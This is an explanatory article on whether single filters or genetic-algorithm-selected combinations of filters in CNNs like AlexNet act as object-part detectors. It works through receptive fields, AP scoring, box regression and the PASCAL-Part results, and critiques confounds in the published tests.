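# Do Individual Convolutional Filters Detect Object Parts? Tests with Single Filters and Filter Combinations

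## Filters, object parts and what it means to detect a part

A convolutional neural network is an image-recognition model built from layers of filters, which are small learned pattern-matchers that slide across a picture and respond wherever their pattern appears. Engineers train one as a classifier on photographs labelled only with the name of the object in each, such as "bicycle" or "cat". The image patches that most strongly activate a filter in the later layers often show the same part, such as a wheel or a dog's face. Such a filter seems to detect an object part, even though the training labels don't name parts. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to measure whether such filters really do this, and the answer depends a good deal on what "detect" means.

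### How a filter works

A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath them and adds up the products to get the filter's activation. The grid of activations over all positions is the filter's feature map. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a very small example. The image is 6 pixels high and 8 wide, with four black (0) columns in the middle and white (1) on both sides. The filter has two weights side by side, 1 and −1. Where neighboring pixels in a row are the same color, the two products cancel and the activation is 0. From left to right, the activation is 1 where white changes to black and −1 where black changes to white. If the image is turned on its side, the whole feature map is 0, because this filter responds only to vertical edges.

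Training can produce such weights. In the same chapter, a filter that starts with random weights reaches roughly 1.04 and −0.93 after ten rounds of correction against the correct feature map. A real classifier is trained without correct feature maps. Training adjusts all the filters in all the layers together so that the final output identifies the object, and the pattern each filter ends up matching is a by-product.

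After the multiplying and adding, the network usually sets negative activations to zero. Some layers then shrink the feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called max pooling. The next layer's filters slide over the resulting stack of feature maps instead of over pixels, so a second-layer filter can match an arrangement of edges, and a filter further up can match an arrangement of those arrangements. Filters further up also draw on more of the input image. The region of the image that can affect one activation is called its receptive field. It covers four pixels for a 2-by-2 filter and nine for a second 2-by-2 filter on top of the first.

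### AlexNet, VGG-16 and their receptive fields

The experiments on part detection rely heavily on two networks, both long since outperformed as classifiers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the older one, AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, and three fully connected layers turn the last feature maps into a score for each class. The filters measure 11 by 11 in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second and 3 by 3 in the rest. Feature maps in the last three convolutional layers are only 13 by 13, so a layer-5 filter has 169 activations per image.

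Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built deep networks from small filters. Their 16-layer network, VGG-16, has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three fully connected layers. Each convolutional layer has 64 filters in the first block and 512 in the last two. Every filter is 3 by 3, but stacked layers can span the same area as a larger filter. Two layers in a row span 5 by 5 pixels, and three span 7 by 7. Stacking also takes fewer weights. With C input and C output feature maps, three 3-by-3 layers need 27C² weights, while a single 7-by-7 layer needs 49C².

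For networks like these, in which each layer feeds only the next, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width r of the receptive field as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l, and sₗ is its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. Because the strides multiply, the field widens quickly. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time. The pooling window after them is 3 wide, so the field grows to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. The second convolutional layer widens it to 19 + 4 × 8 = 51. By the fifth convolutional layer the field is 163 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 it reaches 196.

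On those figures a late filter takes in most of the object, but most of that region has little effect on the filter's activation. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, covered small patches of an image one at a time, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recorded how much each patch changed a filter's activation. After AlexNet's final pooling step, the width they measured averaged about 70 pixels, compared with a theoretical width of 195. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise found that influence follows a bell curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. A late filter can therefore be local enough to respond to a part such as an ear or a wheel, although its theoretical field is a poor guide to where the part begins and ends.

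Filters respond to more complex patterns in higher layers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied a network closely related to AlexNet and found corners and edges in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole dogs and keyboards in layer 5. Part detectors, if they exist, are therefore most likely to be in the upper layers.

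### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a layer-5 filter detects wheels may mean only that it sometimes fires on a wheel. A few images are enough to establish that, but the same filter might fire just as strongly on dinner plates.

A stronger interpretation is that the filter fires on most wheels and on little else. The term "part detector" should mean this. Showing it requires counting, across a large set of images, how many wheels the filter misses and how often it fires where there is no wheel.

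Someone who says that a filter detects wheels may instead mean that the network uses the filter's response to wheels to recognise cars. Counting the filter's responses can't show whether this is true, so testing it requires switching off the filter, or covering the wheel, and seeing what happens to the score for "car".

In real networks, the strongest feature map can respond to a different part of an object than the one that matters most to the classifier. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and tracked both the strongest layer-5 feature map and the classifier's output. The feature map responded to the text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

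The patterns useful for recognition also may not be the ones people have words for. Zhou and colleagues point out that the mouth, eyes and nose are named, functional parts of a face, and that a network might do equally well by dividing the face quite differently. A filter that detects the lower half of a wheel plus a strip of road could be excellent for recognising cars and still fail every test for "wheel".

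In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari mainly address the second claim. They took a list of parts that people name and counted how many have a filter, or a combination of filters, that works as a detector in a network trained without part labels. Their main network, an AlexNet, was trained with slightly more information than object names, because after training on image labels it was trained further with boxes drawn around whole objects. The boxes make parts easier to learn because a wheel, for example, then appears at a similar size and place each time.

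### Where the belief came from

Images of what activates filters contributed a lot to the idea that filters detect parts. Zeiler and Fergus took a single activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse down to the pixels, which gave an image of the structure that caused the activation. They showed the nine strongest activations for a random subset of filters. Nine images from a validation set of 50,000, however persuasive, cannot show how many dogs' faces a filter misses or what else activates it moderately. Even the top nine can mislead, as with one layer-5 filter whose image patches seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

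They ran one quantitative test, in which they masked the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs facing the camera and checked whether a layer's activations changed in the same direction from dog to dog. In layer 5, masking an eye scored about 0.07 and masking a random region scored 0.107, where lower means more consistent. This is evidence that the layer as a whole carries some information about eyes, but it comes from only five images, and the same result could occur even if no single filter responded to eyes.

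*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) is also often cited for the belief that individual filters detect object parts, although it did not examine single filters. It computed which pixels of an image most affect the score for a class, and generated artificial images that raise that score. Recognisable pieces of an animal in such an image suggest that the class score depends on them, but do not show whether any one filter is responsible.

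Zhou and colleagues came closer to a measurement. They showed online workers the 60 images that most strongly activated a filter, cropped to the region of the response, and asked them to name the common theme, mark the images that did not fit it, and assign the theme to one of six categories, including "object part". In each layer, around 60% of filters had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Workers labelled one filter in a network trained on scenes "legs", and 96% of its images fitted. That percentage is a kind of precision, but only among these top images, because workers never saw legs that failed to activate the filter. Later researchers re-tested filters picked this way more broadly.

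Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attributed most of the earlier evidence to "casual visual inspection" of a few images. This concerned them because other researchers were building on that evidence. Parts are useful for recognition because they vary less in appearance than whole objects and are less affected by changes of pose. For example, Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), in *Detect What You Can*, built an animal detector that models the whole body, head, torso and legs separately and drops any that are hard to find in a given photograph. It beat the best earlier method by 4.1 points, but it needed part labels drawn by hand. If filters already detected parts, those labels would be unnecessary. Simon and Rodner had built a system on constellations of filter responses, and Xiao and colleagues had grouped filters by the part of a bird they seemed to match. Such systems can work well even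 if most filters do not detect parts, so their success was weak evidence that filters are part detectors.

### Scoring a detector

Whether a detection counts as a hit usually depends on how well the detector's box overlaps the box around the real part. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two 10-by-10 boxes are offset sideways by 4, they share 60 units of area and cover 140, for an IoU of 0.43. If they are offset by 5, the IoU drops to 0.33. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues accept a detection at an IoU of 0.4 or above, a threshold they took from Chen and colleagues, so the first example is a hit and the second is a miss. A detector therefore has to locate the part as well as recognize it.

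Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true instances that the detector finds. Either is easy to raise on its own. A filter that fires only once, on an obvious wheel, has perfect precision, and one that fires everywhere may have perfect recall. Average precision (AP) combines the two measures. The researcher ranks all detections by activation strength, goes down the list, and records the precision each time a new true instance is found. AP is the sum of those precisions divided by the number of true instances, on a scale from 0 to 100.

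Say the images contain four wheels and the filter makes three detections:

| Rank | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hit | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | miss | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | hit | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The hits contribute 1 and 0.67 and the two undetected wheels contribute nothing, so AP is (1 + 0.67)/4, or about 42. AP also depends on the order of the detections. If the miss had come first, the same three detections would have scored (0.5 + 0.67)/4, or about 29, because the filter's strongest activation would have been on something other than a wheel.

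A filter that finds all four wheels but produces four false alarms before each one has perfect recall. Its precision is 0.2 at every hit, so its AP is 20. The two measures also differ widely in practice. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted 34 of their 105 parts as detected based on AP, and 71 based on recall alone. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of AP over all the parts.

### The labelled parts

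This scoring requires images with the parts marked. Chen and colleagues marked them for their animal detector. Their dataset, PASCAL-Part, adds part outlines to PASCAL VOC 2010, a standard collection of photographs covering 20 object classes. The labels are finer than most purposes need, down to the left front paw of a cat. Four classes (boat, chair, dining table and sofa) have no parts marked.

Before using the list of parts, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a box around each outline and merged labels that differ only in position, so a car's front-left and back-left wheels both became "car-wheel". They also joined upper and lower arms into one "person-arm". They removed parts that averaged 15 pixels or less across, such as eyebrows, and parts with ten or fewer examples, such as the bicycle headlight, which had one. That left 105 parts of 16 object classes. Parts of different classes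 are counted separately, such as a car's wheel and a bicycle's wheel.

A few of the entries are odd choices for a test of part detection. "Bus-leftside" is more a viewpoint than a part, and the body of a bottle is nearly the whole bottle. The dataset also lacks labels for some parts, such as car door handles, so the test would miss a filter that fired on every door handle in the images.

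## Turning a single filter into a part detector

A filter produces a grid of activations, while a part label is a box on a photograph. To score filters against the labels, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues turned each filter's activations into boxes. The conversion helps the filter a lot, and for some parts it may account for much of the score.

### From activations to boxes

A layer-5 filter can be treated as a detector for a part such as "bicycle-wheel". On a picture of a bicycle, every local maximum of the filter's feature map (a position with a higher activation than its neighbours) counts as a detection, with the activation as its score. The doctoral thesis *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection* (Gonzalez-Garcia, 2017) adds that there is no minimum activation, so even weak peaks count. This lowers a good filter's AP only slightly, because AP depends on the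 ranking of detections and weak peaks rank last.

The simplest box for a detection is the receptive field of the peak, but it fits badly. Every receptive field in a layer is a square of the same size, whereas legs are long and thin, and in layer 5 the square is much bigger than an ear. The filter may also respond to the bottom of a part rather than its middle. Box regression therefore uses a fitted linear map to move and resize the box. Each pairing of a filter with a part has its own regressor, which makes 26,880 regressors for 256 layer-5 filters and 105 parts.

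Each regressor has 11 inputs: the peak's position (x, y), measured at the centre of its receptive field, and the nine activations in the 3-by-3 block around the peak. Call this list γ. The regressor predicts a box with centre (X, Y), width W and height H:

X = x + d₁(γ)

Y = y + d₂(γ)

W = d₃(γ)

H = d₄(γ)

Each d is a weighted sum of the 11 inputs, with its own weights. The first two equations shift the box away from the peak, and the last two set its size directly, regardless of the receptive field's size.

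To fit the weights, the authors took every peak whose centre lies inside a labelled box of the part and paired it with that box. For each of the four outputs they chose the weights w that minimise

Σₖ pₖ (tₖ − w · γₖ)²

Here k indexes the pairs and pₖ is the activation at the peak. The target tₖ is the true horizontal or vertical shift for d₁ and d₂, and the true width or height for d₃ and d₄. Multiplying by pₖ gives errors on strong peaks more weight, so the boxes fit best where the filter responds most strongly.

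Suppose a wheel is 80 pixels across and a filter always fires 30 pixels below the wheel's centre. The filter's receptive field is 163 pixels wide and contains the whole wheel, but its IoU with the wheel is 0.24, so the detection counts as a miss. A fitted regressor moves the centre up by 30 pixels and shrinks the box to 80 by 80, so the box matches the wheel and counts as a hit.

Several peaks may produce nearly the same box, so a standard step called non-maximum suppression keeps the strongest detection and deletes its duplicates. The filter's score for the part is the AP of the remaining detections, with the usual IoU threshold of 0.4 for a correct detection.

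The authors use regression because they think a filter that keeps firing at the same place relative to a part should count as a detector of it, even if its receptive field fits the part loosely. That seems fair for the wheel. Without regression, the test would mostly measure the size of the receptive field. To reach an IoU of 0.4, a part inside a 163-pixel square receptive field has to fill 40% of the square, or about a fifth of the whole input image, and few parts are that big. When the authors scored the raw receptive fields in layer 5, the best filters averaged 6.1 mAP and detected only large parts such as bird torsos and bottle bodies. With regression, the average was 19.0, and cats' ears and cows' muzzles became detectable to some degree.

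### Conditions that favour the filters

The test was deliberately easy, so that a low score would be informative. Each photograph was cropped to the object's labelled box plus a thin margin of background, then stretched to a fixed size. The network had been trained on crops of this kind. For "cow-head", the filters were run only on crops of cows.

A good score therefore shows only that a filter fires on the part and on "little else" within the same object and its margin. A filter for car wheels is not tested on dinner plates or on streets without cars, and firing on dogs doesn't lower its score.

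The researchers also scored the filters on photographs from the network's own training set. The network had learned from these images without part labels, so it had not memorised where the wheels were. The regressors, however, were trained on the part boxes, and the researchers then picked the best of up to 384 filters for each part by its AP on the same images. Both steps push scores up. The risk is greatest for rare parts, which may have as few as 11 labelled examples, while each regressor output has 11 weights to fit. Scores on held-out images would probably be lower, though the difference may be small for common parts such as people's heads.

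All of this makes the failures more convincing than the successes. If no filter can find a cat's tail even in a tight crop of a cat, with a regressor fitted to cats' tails, then the layer probably has no single filter for cats' tails. A high score is harder to interpret, because the crop and the regressor may have contributed to it.

### Single-filter scores

For every part and layer, the authors recorded the AP of the best single filter. A selection shows how much the parts differ:

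| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle-body | 73.0 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 83.4 | 81.0 |
| Horse-torso | 48.7 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Cow-torso | 43.1 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| Person-head | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 |
| Bicycle-wheel | 14.2 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Cat-head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 53.9 |
| Car-wheel | 3.5 | 9.5 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 35.4 |
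| Cat-ear | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 17.5 |
| Cat-eye | 0.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Person-foot | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 |

The mean score rises with every layer, as expected, but individual scores vary very widely. Gonzalez-Garcia notes that this variance makes it hard to combine or compare scores across parts.

People's heads provide the strongest evidence that a single filter can detect a part. One layer-5 filter scores 58.2 on heads, and a search for filter combinations found none that did better. Bicycle wheels come close, at 57.1. The best layer-5 filters for people's feet and cats' eyes score only 1.6 and 4.3, so they barely detect those parts.

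Higher layers do not always detect small parts better. Scores for cats' eyes peak at 10.8 in layer 3, while those for dogs' eyes reach 6.8 in layer 2 and fall to 0.3 in layer 5. One likely reason is that small features get lost in higher layers or merge into filters for whole faces. Even in the best layer, the scores for eyes are far too low for a filter to count as an eye detector.

Part size explains much of the spread in AP. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between a part's average size relative to its object and its AP in layer 5, though they used the scores of the best filter combinations rather than single filters. Bicycle and motorbike wheels and people's heads are exceptions, scoring around 60 even though they take up only about 20% of the object.

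The authors concluded that small parts emerge less in the network. The scoring itself probably contributes to the correlation, because the same pixel error lowers a small box's IoU much more. A 100-pixel box shifted by 5 pixels in both directions still has an IoU of 0.82 with the original, while a 20-pixel box shifted the same way has an IoU of 0.39, just too low to count as a hit. Neighbouring positions in a layer-5 feature map are 16 pixels apart in the input, so the regressor must use the 3-by-3 block of activations to estimate a position between grid points if it is to place a 20-pixel box well. A filter could respond reliably to ears and still get a poor AP because its boxes are a few pixels off.

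### How much do the crop and the regressor contribute?

A layer-1 filter covers 11 by 11 pixels, which is enough for an edge or a patch of colour but too small to recognise a torso. Yet the best layer-1 filter in the table reaches an AP of 73.0 on bottle bodies, 48.7 on horse torsos and 43.1 on cow torsos. Since a filter can reach 48.7 without recognising a torso, an AP of 65.2 in layer 5 may not show that the filter recognises the part either.

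The authors noticed the torso detections in layer 1 and attribute them to regression, which they say appropriately enlarges the filters' tiny receptive fields. They add that without regression these filters score zero on the same parts. That zero was inevitable, since an 11-by-11 box cannot reach an IoU of 0.4 with anything larger than about 17 by 17 pixels. Their explanation also leaves open how the regressor gets the size and position of a torso from the response to an edge.

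The torso detections probably come mostly from the crop. Every horse was stretched to the same frame, so the torso usually lies near the middle and fills much of the picture. The regressor takes each peak's position as an input. Suppose the torso's centre is always at pixel 112 and the filter responds to edges all over the horse. The correct shift for a peak at x is then 112 − x, so a weight of −1 on x cancels the peak's position and sends every box to the middle. (The published formula has no constant term to supply the 112, so a real fit could only approximate this.) Non-maximum suppression then merges the overlapping boxes into one or a few. The resulting torso detector hardly depends on what the filter responds to.

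A fixed box can score well under these rules. A box covering the middle 70% of the crop's width and height has an IoU of 0.41 with a torso inside it that is half the crop's width and 40% of its height. Suppose every crop contains one torso, and the detector places one fixed box in each crop, matching the torso in 70% of them. If the crops are ranked in random order, precision stays near 0.7 throughout the list and recall ends at 0.7, giving an AP of about 49. This is close to the 48.7 that the best layer-1 filter scored on horse torsos.

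This is an inference from the published scores. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report no position-only control, such as placing the average torso box in every horse crop or fitting the regressors to the peaks of filters with random weights. Either control would show how much of each score comes from the part's usual position in the crop.

The same researchers found some support for this in later work on a purpose-built part detector, *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2017). They overlaid all the labelled boxes for a part, positioned relative to the object's box, and found that parts have very characteristic places and sizes. Car wheels, for example, cluster in three spots, only two of which are occupied when the car is in profile. They then trained a network module to suggest boxes for a part from the appearance of the whole object,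 without looking at the part. Adding this and other information about the object to an ordinary part detector raised its score by 5 mAP. So the object's box does provide usable information about where its parts are, though the gain doesn't show how much position alone contributed.

A full table in an earlier version of the original paper allows a rough check of how many parts the objection applies to. The authors later set 30 AP as the level at which a part counts as detected. A single layer-1 filter already passes 30 on ten parts: the torsos of birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep, the body of a bottle, the front car of a train (labelled its "head"), the screen of a television and the plant in a potted plant. Nearly all of these parts make up most of the object, so passing the threshold on them reveals very little about what a filter matches.

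A single layer-5 filter scores above 30 on 23 parts, including those ten. Combining filters raises the total to 34. Of the other 13 parts, five are the viewpoint-like labels for sides of buses and cars. The remaining eight are much harder to explain away: the wheels of bicycles, motorbikes and cars, the heads of cats, dogs and people, and people's hair and torsos. A person's head also has one typical place in the crop, but the best layer-1 filter, with the same crop and the same kind of regressor, scores only 6.6 on it, while a layer-5 filter scores 58.2. Something in the higher layers is responding to heads, or at least to something that accompanies heads closely enough to locate them.

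Layer 1 is only a rough control. Edges carry some information about the image, so its scores don't depend on position alone. A layer-5 filter that scores 82.2 on sheep torsos, against 43.6 in layer 1, may well respond to woolly bodies. But a high score is much stronger evidence that the filter matches the part when the part is a wheel than when it is a torso.

### Selecting filters for the parts of birds

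An earlier attempt to use single filters as part detectors did not use the regressor. In *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014) wanted to tell bird species apart. This depends on details such as the colour of the throat, so it helps to find the throat first. They found that a network trained on ordinary object photographs already contained filters that could locate such parts.

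Their network had the same architecture as AlexNet, and they did not retrain it on birds. The test images came from CUB200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 15 labelled part positions. For each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer, they used the gradient method that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had applied to class scores to find the pixels that the filter's total response after pooling was most sensitive to. They then fitted two clusters to these pixels and took the centre of the more prominent one as the filter's location in that image.

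Selection was simple. For each part, they chose the filter whose location was closest on average to the labelled position in the training images:

k* = argminₖ Σᵢ ‖μᵢₖ − zᵢ‖²

where μᵢₖ is the location of filter k in image i and zᵢ is the true position of the part. Nothing moves the filter's location afterwards. A filter that always fires just below the beak gets no credit for being consistent, only a penalty for the distance, so in this respect the test is stricter than the later one.

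It is looser in other respects. Each filter gives one location per image, so there are no false alarms to count, and the location needs no width or height. On test images, the average error was 0.16 of the diagonal of the bird's box when the search was limited to that box, and 0.17 when it covered the whole photograph. A competing method that copied part positions from similar training images had an error of 0.18. If the bird's box measures 300 by 400 pixels, an error of 0.16 is 80 pixels, enough to miss most birds' beaks.

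The error ranged from 0.10 for the throat to 0.33 for the tail. Filter 208 was the best match for the beak, crown, forehead, both eyes, nape, throat and breast. Another filter was the best match for the belly and both legs, and a third for both wings. Five filters covered all 15 parts. Filter 208 evidently responds to something around a bird's head, so it is plausibly a head detector rather than a beak detector. Being the best match for the beak doesn't show that it detects beaks, because one of the 256 filters has to be closest.

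Simon and colleagues made the kind of comparison that the later paper lacks. They ran the same selection on a network trained from scratch on the bird photographs alone, and the error rose to 0.36. The selection step and the typical position of a bird's parts were the same in both cases, so the first network's lower error must come from what it had learned. The error from always guessing the average position of each part within the box remains unknown.

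They then cut out a square patch around each estimated part, passed it through the network and gave the resulting features to a classifier, along with those of the whole image. With the bird's bounding box supplied, accuracy was 56.0% without parts and 62.5% with the estimated parts. Replacing the estimates with the true positions gave only 62.7%, so the filters were nearly as useful as human labels for this purpose. Part of the reason must be that the classifier didn't need precise positions, since each patch covered a tenth of the image's area and could include the throat even if its centre was well off.

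The following year, Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, dropped the part labels. They looked for filters that keep the same arrangement relative to each other from image to image, on the theory that a filter responding to leaves in the background will fire all over the place while filters on the bird move with it. For each image i they estimated a reference point aᵢ on the object, and for each filter p an offset dₚ from that point, and they looked for the set of filters that makes

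Σ ‖μᵢₚ − aᵢ − dₚ‖²

as small as possible, summed over the images where the filter responds. They solved it by turns: fix the chosen filters and compute the offsets and reference points, then keep the filters that fit best, and repeat. Because a bird looks different from the front and from the side, each species got five such arrangements of ten filters.

On the same bird photographs, now without boxes or part labels, AlexNet scored 52.2% using the whole image only and 68.5% with the selected filters. Filters picked at random scored 60.3%, so half of the gain came from looking more closely at places where any filters responded, which weakens the evidence for part detectors. VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, scored 71.9% with the whole image only, 81.0% with the selected filters and 79.4% with random ones, so random filters produced more than four fifths of the gain.

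Choosing filters whose responses keep a steady arrangement clearly helps, especially in the weaker network. However, it can select filters that respond to a spot between the wing and the branch, since such a spot can be steady too. Simon and Rodner also noted that their method is limited by its assumption that one filter corresponds to one part, and they suggested combining several filters to locate parts more accurately.

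## Searching for filter combinations with a genetic algorithm

A part can look so different from one photograph to the next that no single filter matches it every time. A car's wheel is a circle from the side and a narrow ellipse from near the front. It may fill much or little of the crop, and it may have thin spokes or a solid hubcap. If one layer-5 filter fires on large round wheels and another on small narrow ones, each misses many wheels and gets a low AP, although the two together could make a good detector. Earlier researchers had noticed that one filter often can't cover all the ways an object class can look. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues expected the same of parts, so they also scored sets of filters, treating each set as one detector.

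Choosing the set is difficult because layer 5 has 256 filters, each of which can be included or left out, giving 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible sets. Only a search through every subset is sure to find the best one, and *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size* (2020) gives about 15 candidate features as the practical limit for such a search. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which starts from random sets and, over many generations, keeps the better ones, mixes them and randomly alters them. It scored about 20,000 sets for each part in each layer.

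### Selection, crossover and mutation

The algorithm represents a set of filters as a list of zeros and ones, z = (z₁, …, z_N), where N is the number of filters in the layer and zᵢ = 1 means that filter i is in the set. The set's detections are the union of its members' detections, after each filter's own box regressor for the part has corrected them. The search looks for the list that maximises the AP of this union:

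z* = argmax AP( ⋃ detᵢ ), with the union taken over all i for which zᵢ = 1

Here detᵢ stands for the detections of filter i. In the vocabulary of genetic algorithms, the AP of the union is the candidate's fitness.

The first generation has 200 random lists. Each filter has a 0.02 probability of being in a given list, so a layer-5 list starts with about five filters on average. The algorithm then runs for 100 generations, and three operations turn each generation into the next.

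The search used stochastic universal sampling to choose which candidates become parents. This method lays all 200 candidates end to end along a line, gives each a length proportional to its fitness, and places 200 evenly spaced markers along the line. The candidate under each marker becomes a parent. A candidate with twice the average AP is therefore chosen about twice, and a very weak one may not be chosen at all. Because the markers are evenly spaced, the result depends less on chance than 200 separate draws would.

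Crossover mixes two parents with a probability of 0.7. In the simplest form of crossover, the algorithm cuts both lists at the same place and swaps the ends, so a child might take filters 1 to 100 from one parent and 101 to 256 from the other. If one parent has a good filter for large wheels and the other has one for small wheels, a child may get both.

Mutation flips entries at random, which can add a filter that neither parent had or remove one that both had. The mutation probability of 0.3 is presumably the chance that a candidate mutates at all, because flipping each entry with that probability would change about 77 of the 256 filters each time and disrupt much of what the child inherited.

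With 200 candidates and 100 generations, the search makes 20,000 evaluations, some of them probably repeats. Each evaluation takes fairly little computation because a filter's detections don't depend on which other filters are in the set. The network therefore processes the photographs only once, and scoring a new set only requires merging and ranking the existing detections.

### A worked example with four wheels

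Suppose the photographs contain four wheels. Filter A makes three detections: hits with activations of 9 and 7, and a miss with an activation of 3. Its AP is (1 + 1)/4, or 50. Filter B has a hit at 8, a miss at 5 and a hit at 2, which gives (1 + 0.67)/4, or 42. If the four hits are on four different wheels, the union looks like this:

| Rank | Activation | Filter | Result | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
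| 1 | 9 | A | hit | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | B | hit | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7 | A | hit | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | B | miss | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | A | miss | 0.60 |
| 6 | 2 | B | hit | 0.67 |

The AP is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67)/4, or 92. Two mediocre detectors together make a very good one because each detects the wheels that the other misses. If B had detected the same two wheels as A, the union could not have scored above 50, which is A's score alone.

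A bad addition does a lot of damage. Suppose filter C fires twice, with activations of 10 and 8.5, and misses both times. Its detections take ranks 1 and 3, which pushes every hit down the list. The precisions at the four hits become 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and the AP falls from 92 to 52.5. (The PASCAL VOC scoring rules, which the authors followed, first raise each precision to the highest value at the same or any greater recall. That makes the result 57.5, and it leaves the scores of A, B and their union as they were.)

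C has only two false alarms, but their effect on the union depends on how strong their activations are. The union ranks raw activations from different filters together, although nothing in the network's training ensures that an activation of 8 in one filter is equivalent to an 8 in another. Suppose B had the same detections but with all its activations doubled, to 16, 10 and 4. Its own AP would still be 42, since AP depends only on order. But its false alarm would now outrank both of A's hits, and the union's AP would be 80 instead of 92.

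The search can leave out a filter whose activations are on an unsuitable scale, but it cannot reduce the filter's weight. Some useful combinations may therefore score badly under this rule. Later researchers avoided this problem by learning a weight for each filter.

### How much combining filters helps

The combinations did better than single filters in every layer, with the largest gain in layer 5. The scores below are averages over the 105 parts for the box-trained AlexNet, the authors' main network:

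| Layer | Best single filter (mAP) | Combination (mAP) | Filters in the combination | All filters in the layer (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 6.9 of 96 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 19.1 of 256 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 24.0 of 384 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 17.8 | 21.1 | 24.6 of 384 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 of 256 | 9.2 |

All 256 layer-5 filters together scored only 9.2, less than half the best single filter's score. Most filters are unrelated to any given part, and their false alarms overwhelm the useful detections, as filter C's did in the example.

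A simpler method, called TopFilters, takes the filters with the highest individual APs for each part, using as many as the genetic algorithm selected. In layer 5 it scored 18.8 mAP, slightly worse than the single best filter. The best individual filters often respond to the same aspect of a part, so combining them adds false detections without finding new instances of the part. In one photograph of a car, TopFilters found two wheels but drew a poor box around a third, much smaller one, while the genetic algorithm's set located all three. TopFilters left out 57% of the filters that the genetic algorithm chose.

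This comparison is a little unfair to TopFilters, which used a fixed number of filters whether or not they all helped. With the best number of filters, it would have scored at least 19.0, its score with one filter. Even so, the small wheel example shows that choosing filters that complement each other can help.

The gains differ a lot from part to part:

| Part | Best single filter, layer 5 (AP) | Gain from combining | Filters selected |
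|---|---|---|---|
| Cow-head | 24.6 | +17.1 | 34 |
| Aeroplane-body | 29.3 | +17.0 | 49 |
| Sheep-head | 23.4 | +12.5 | 34 |
| Horse-head | 16.1 | +11.6 | 22 |
| Horse-leg | 23.4 | +9.6 | 14 |
| Car-door | 16.5 | +7.5 | 23 |
| Car-wheel | 35.4 | +4.0 | 17 |
| Cat-tail | 2.2 | +3.9 | 24 |
| Person-foot | 1.6 | +1.0 | 6 |
| Person-head | 58.2 | 0.0 | 1 |

People's heads and hair are the only parts in the published layer-5 table for which the search selected a single filter. For cows' heads, a combination raised the AP from 24.6 to 41.7, so testing only single filters would have badly underestimated how well the layer's filters detect them. For cats' tails and people's feet, combining filters made little difference in absolute terms. Any information layer 5 contains about these parts is not in a form that a union of filters can use.

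Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report that a combination always did at least as well as the best single filter, and they take this as a sign that different filters learn different appearances of the same part. The lack of losses is weak evidence, because the search could choose any single filter on its own, so a search that works properly will never do worse than the best one on the images it optimises for. The size of the gains, and the failure of TopFilters to match them, are better evidence.

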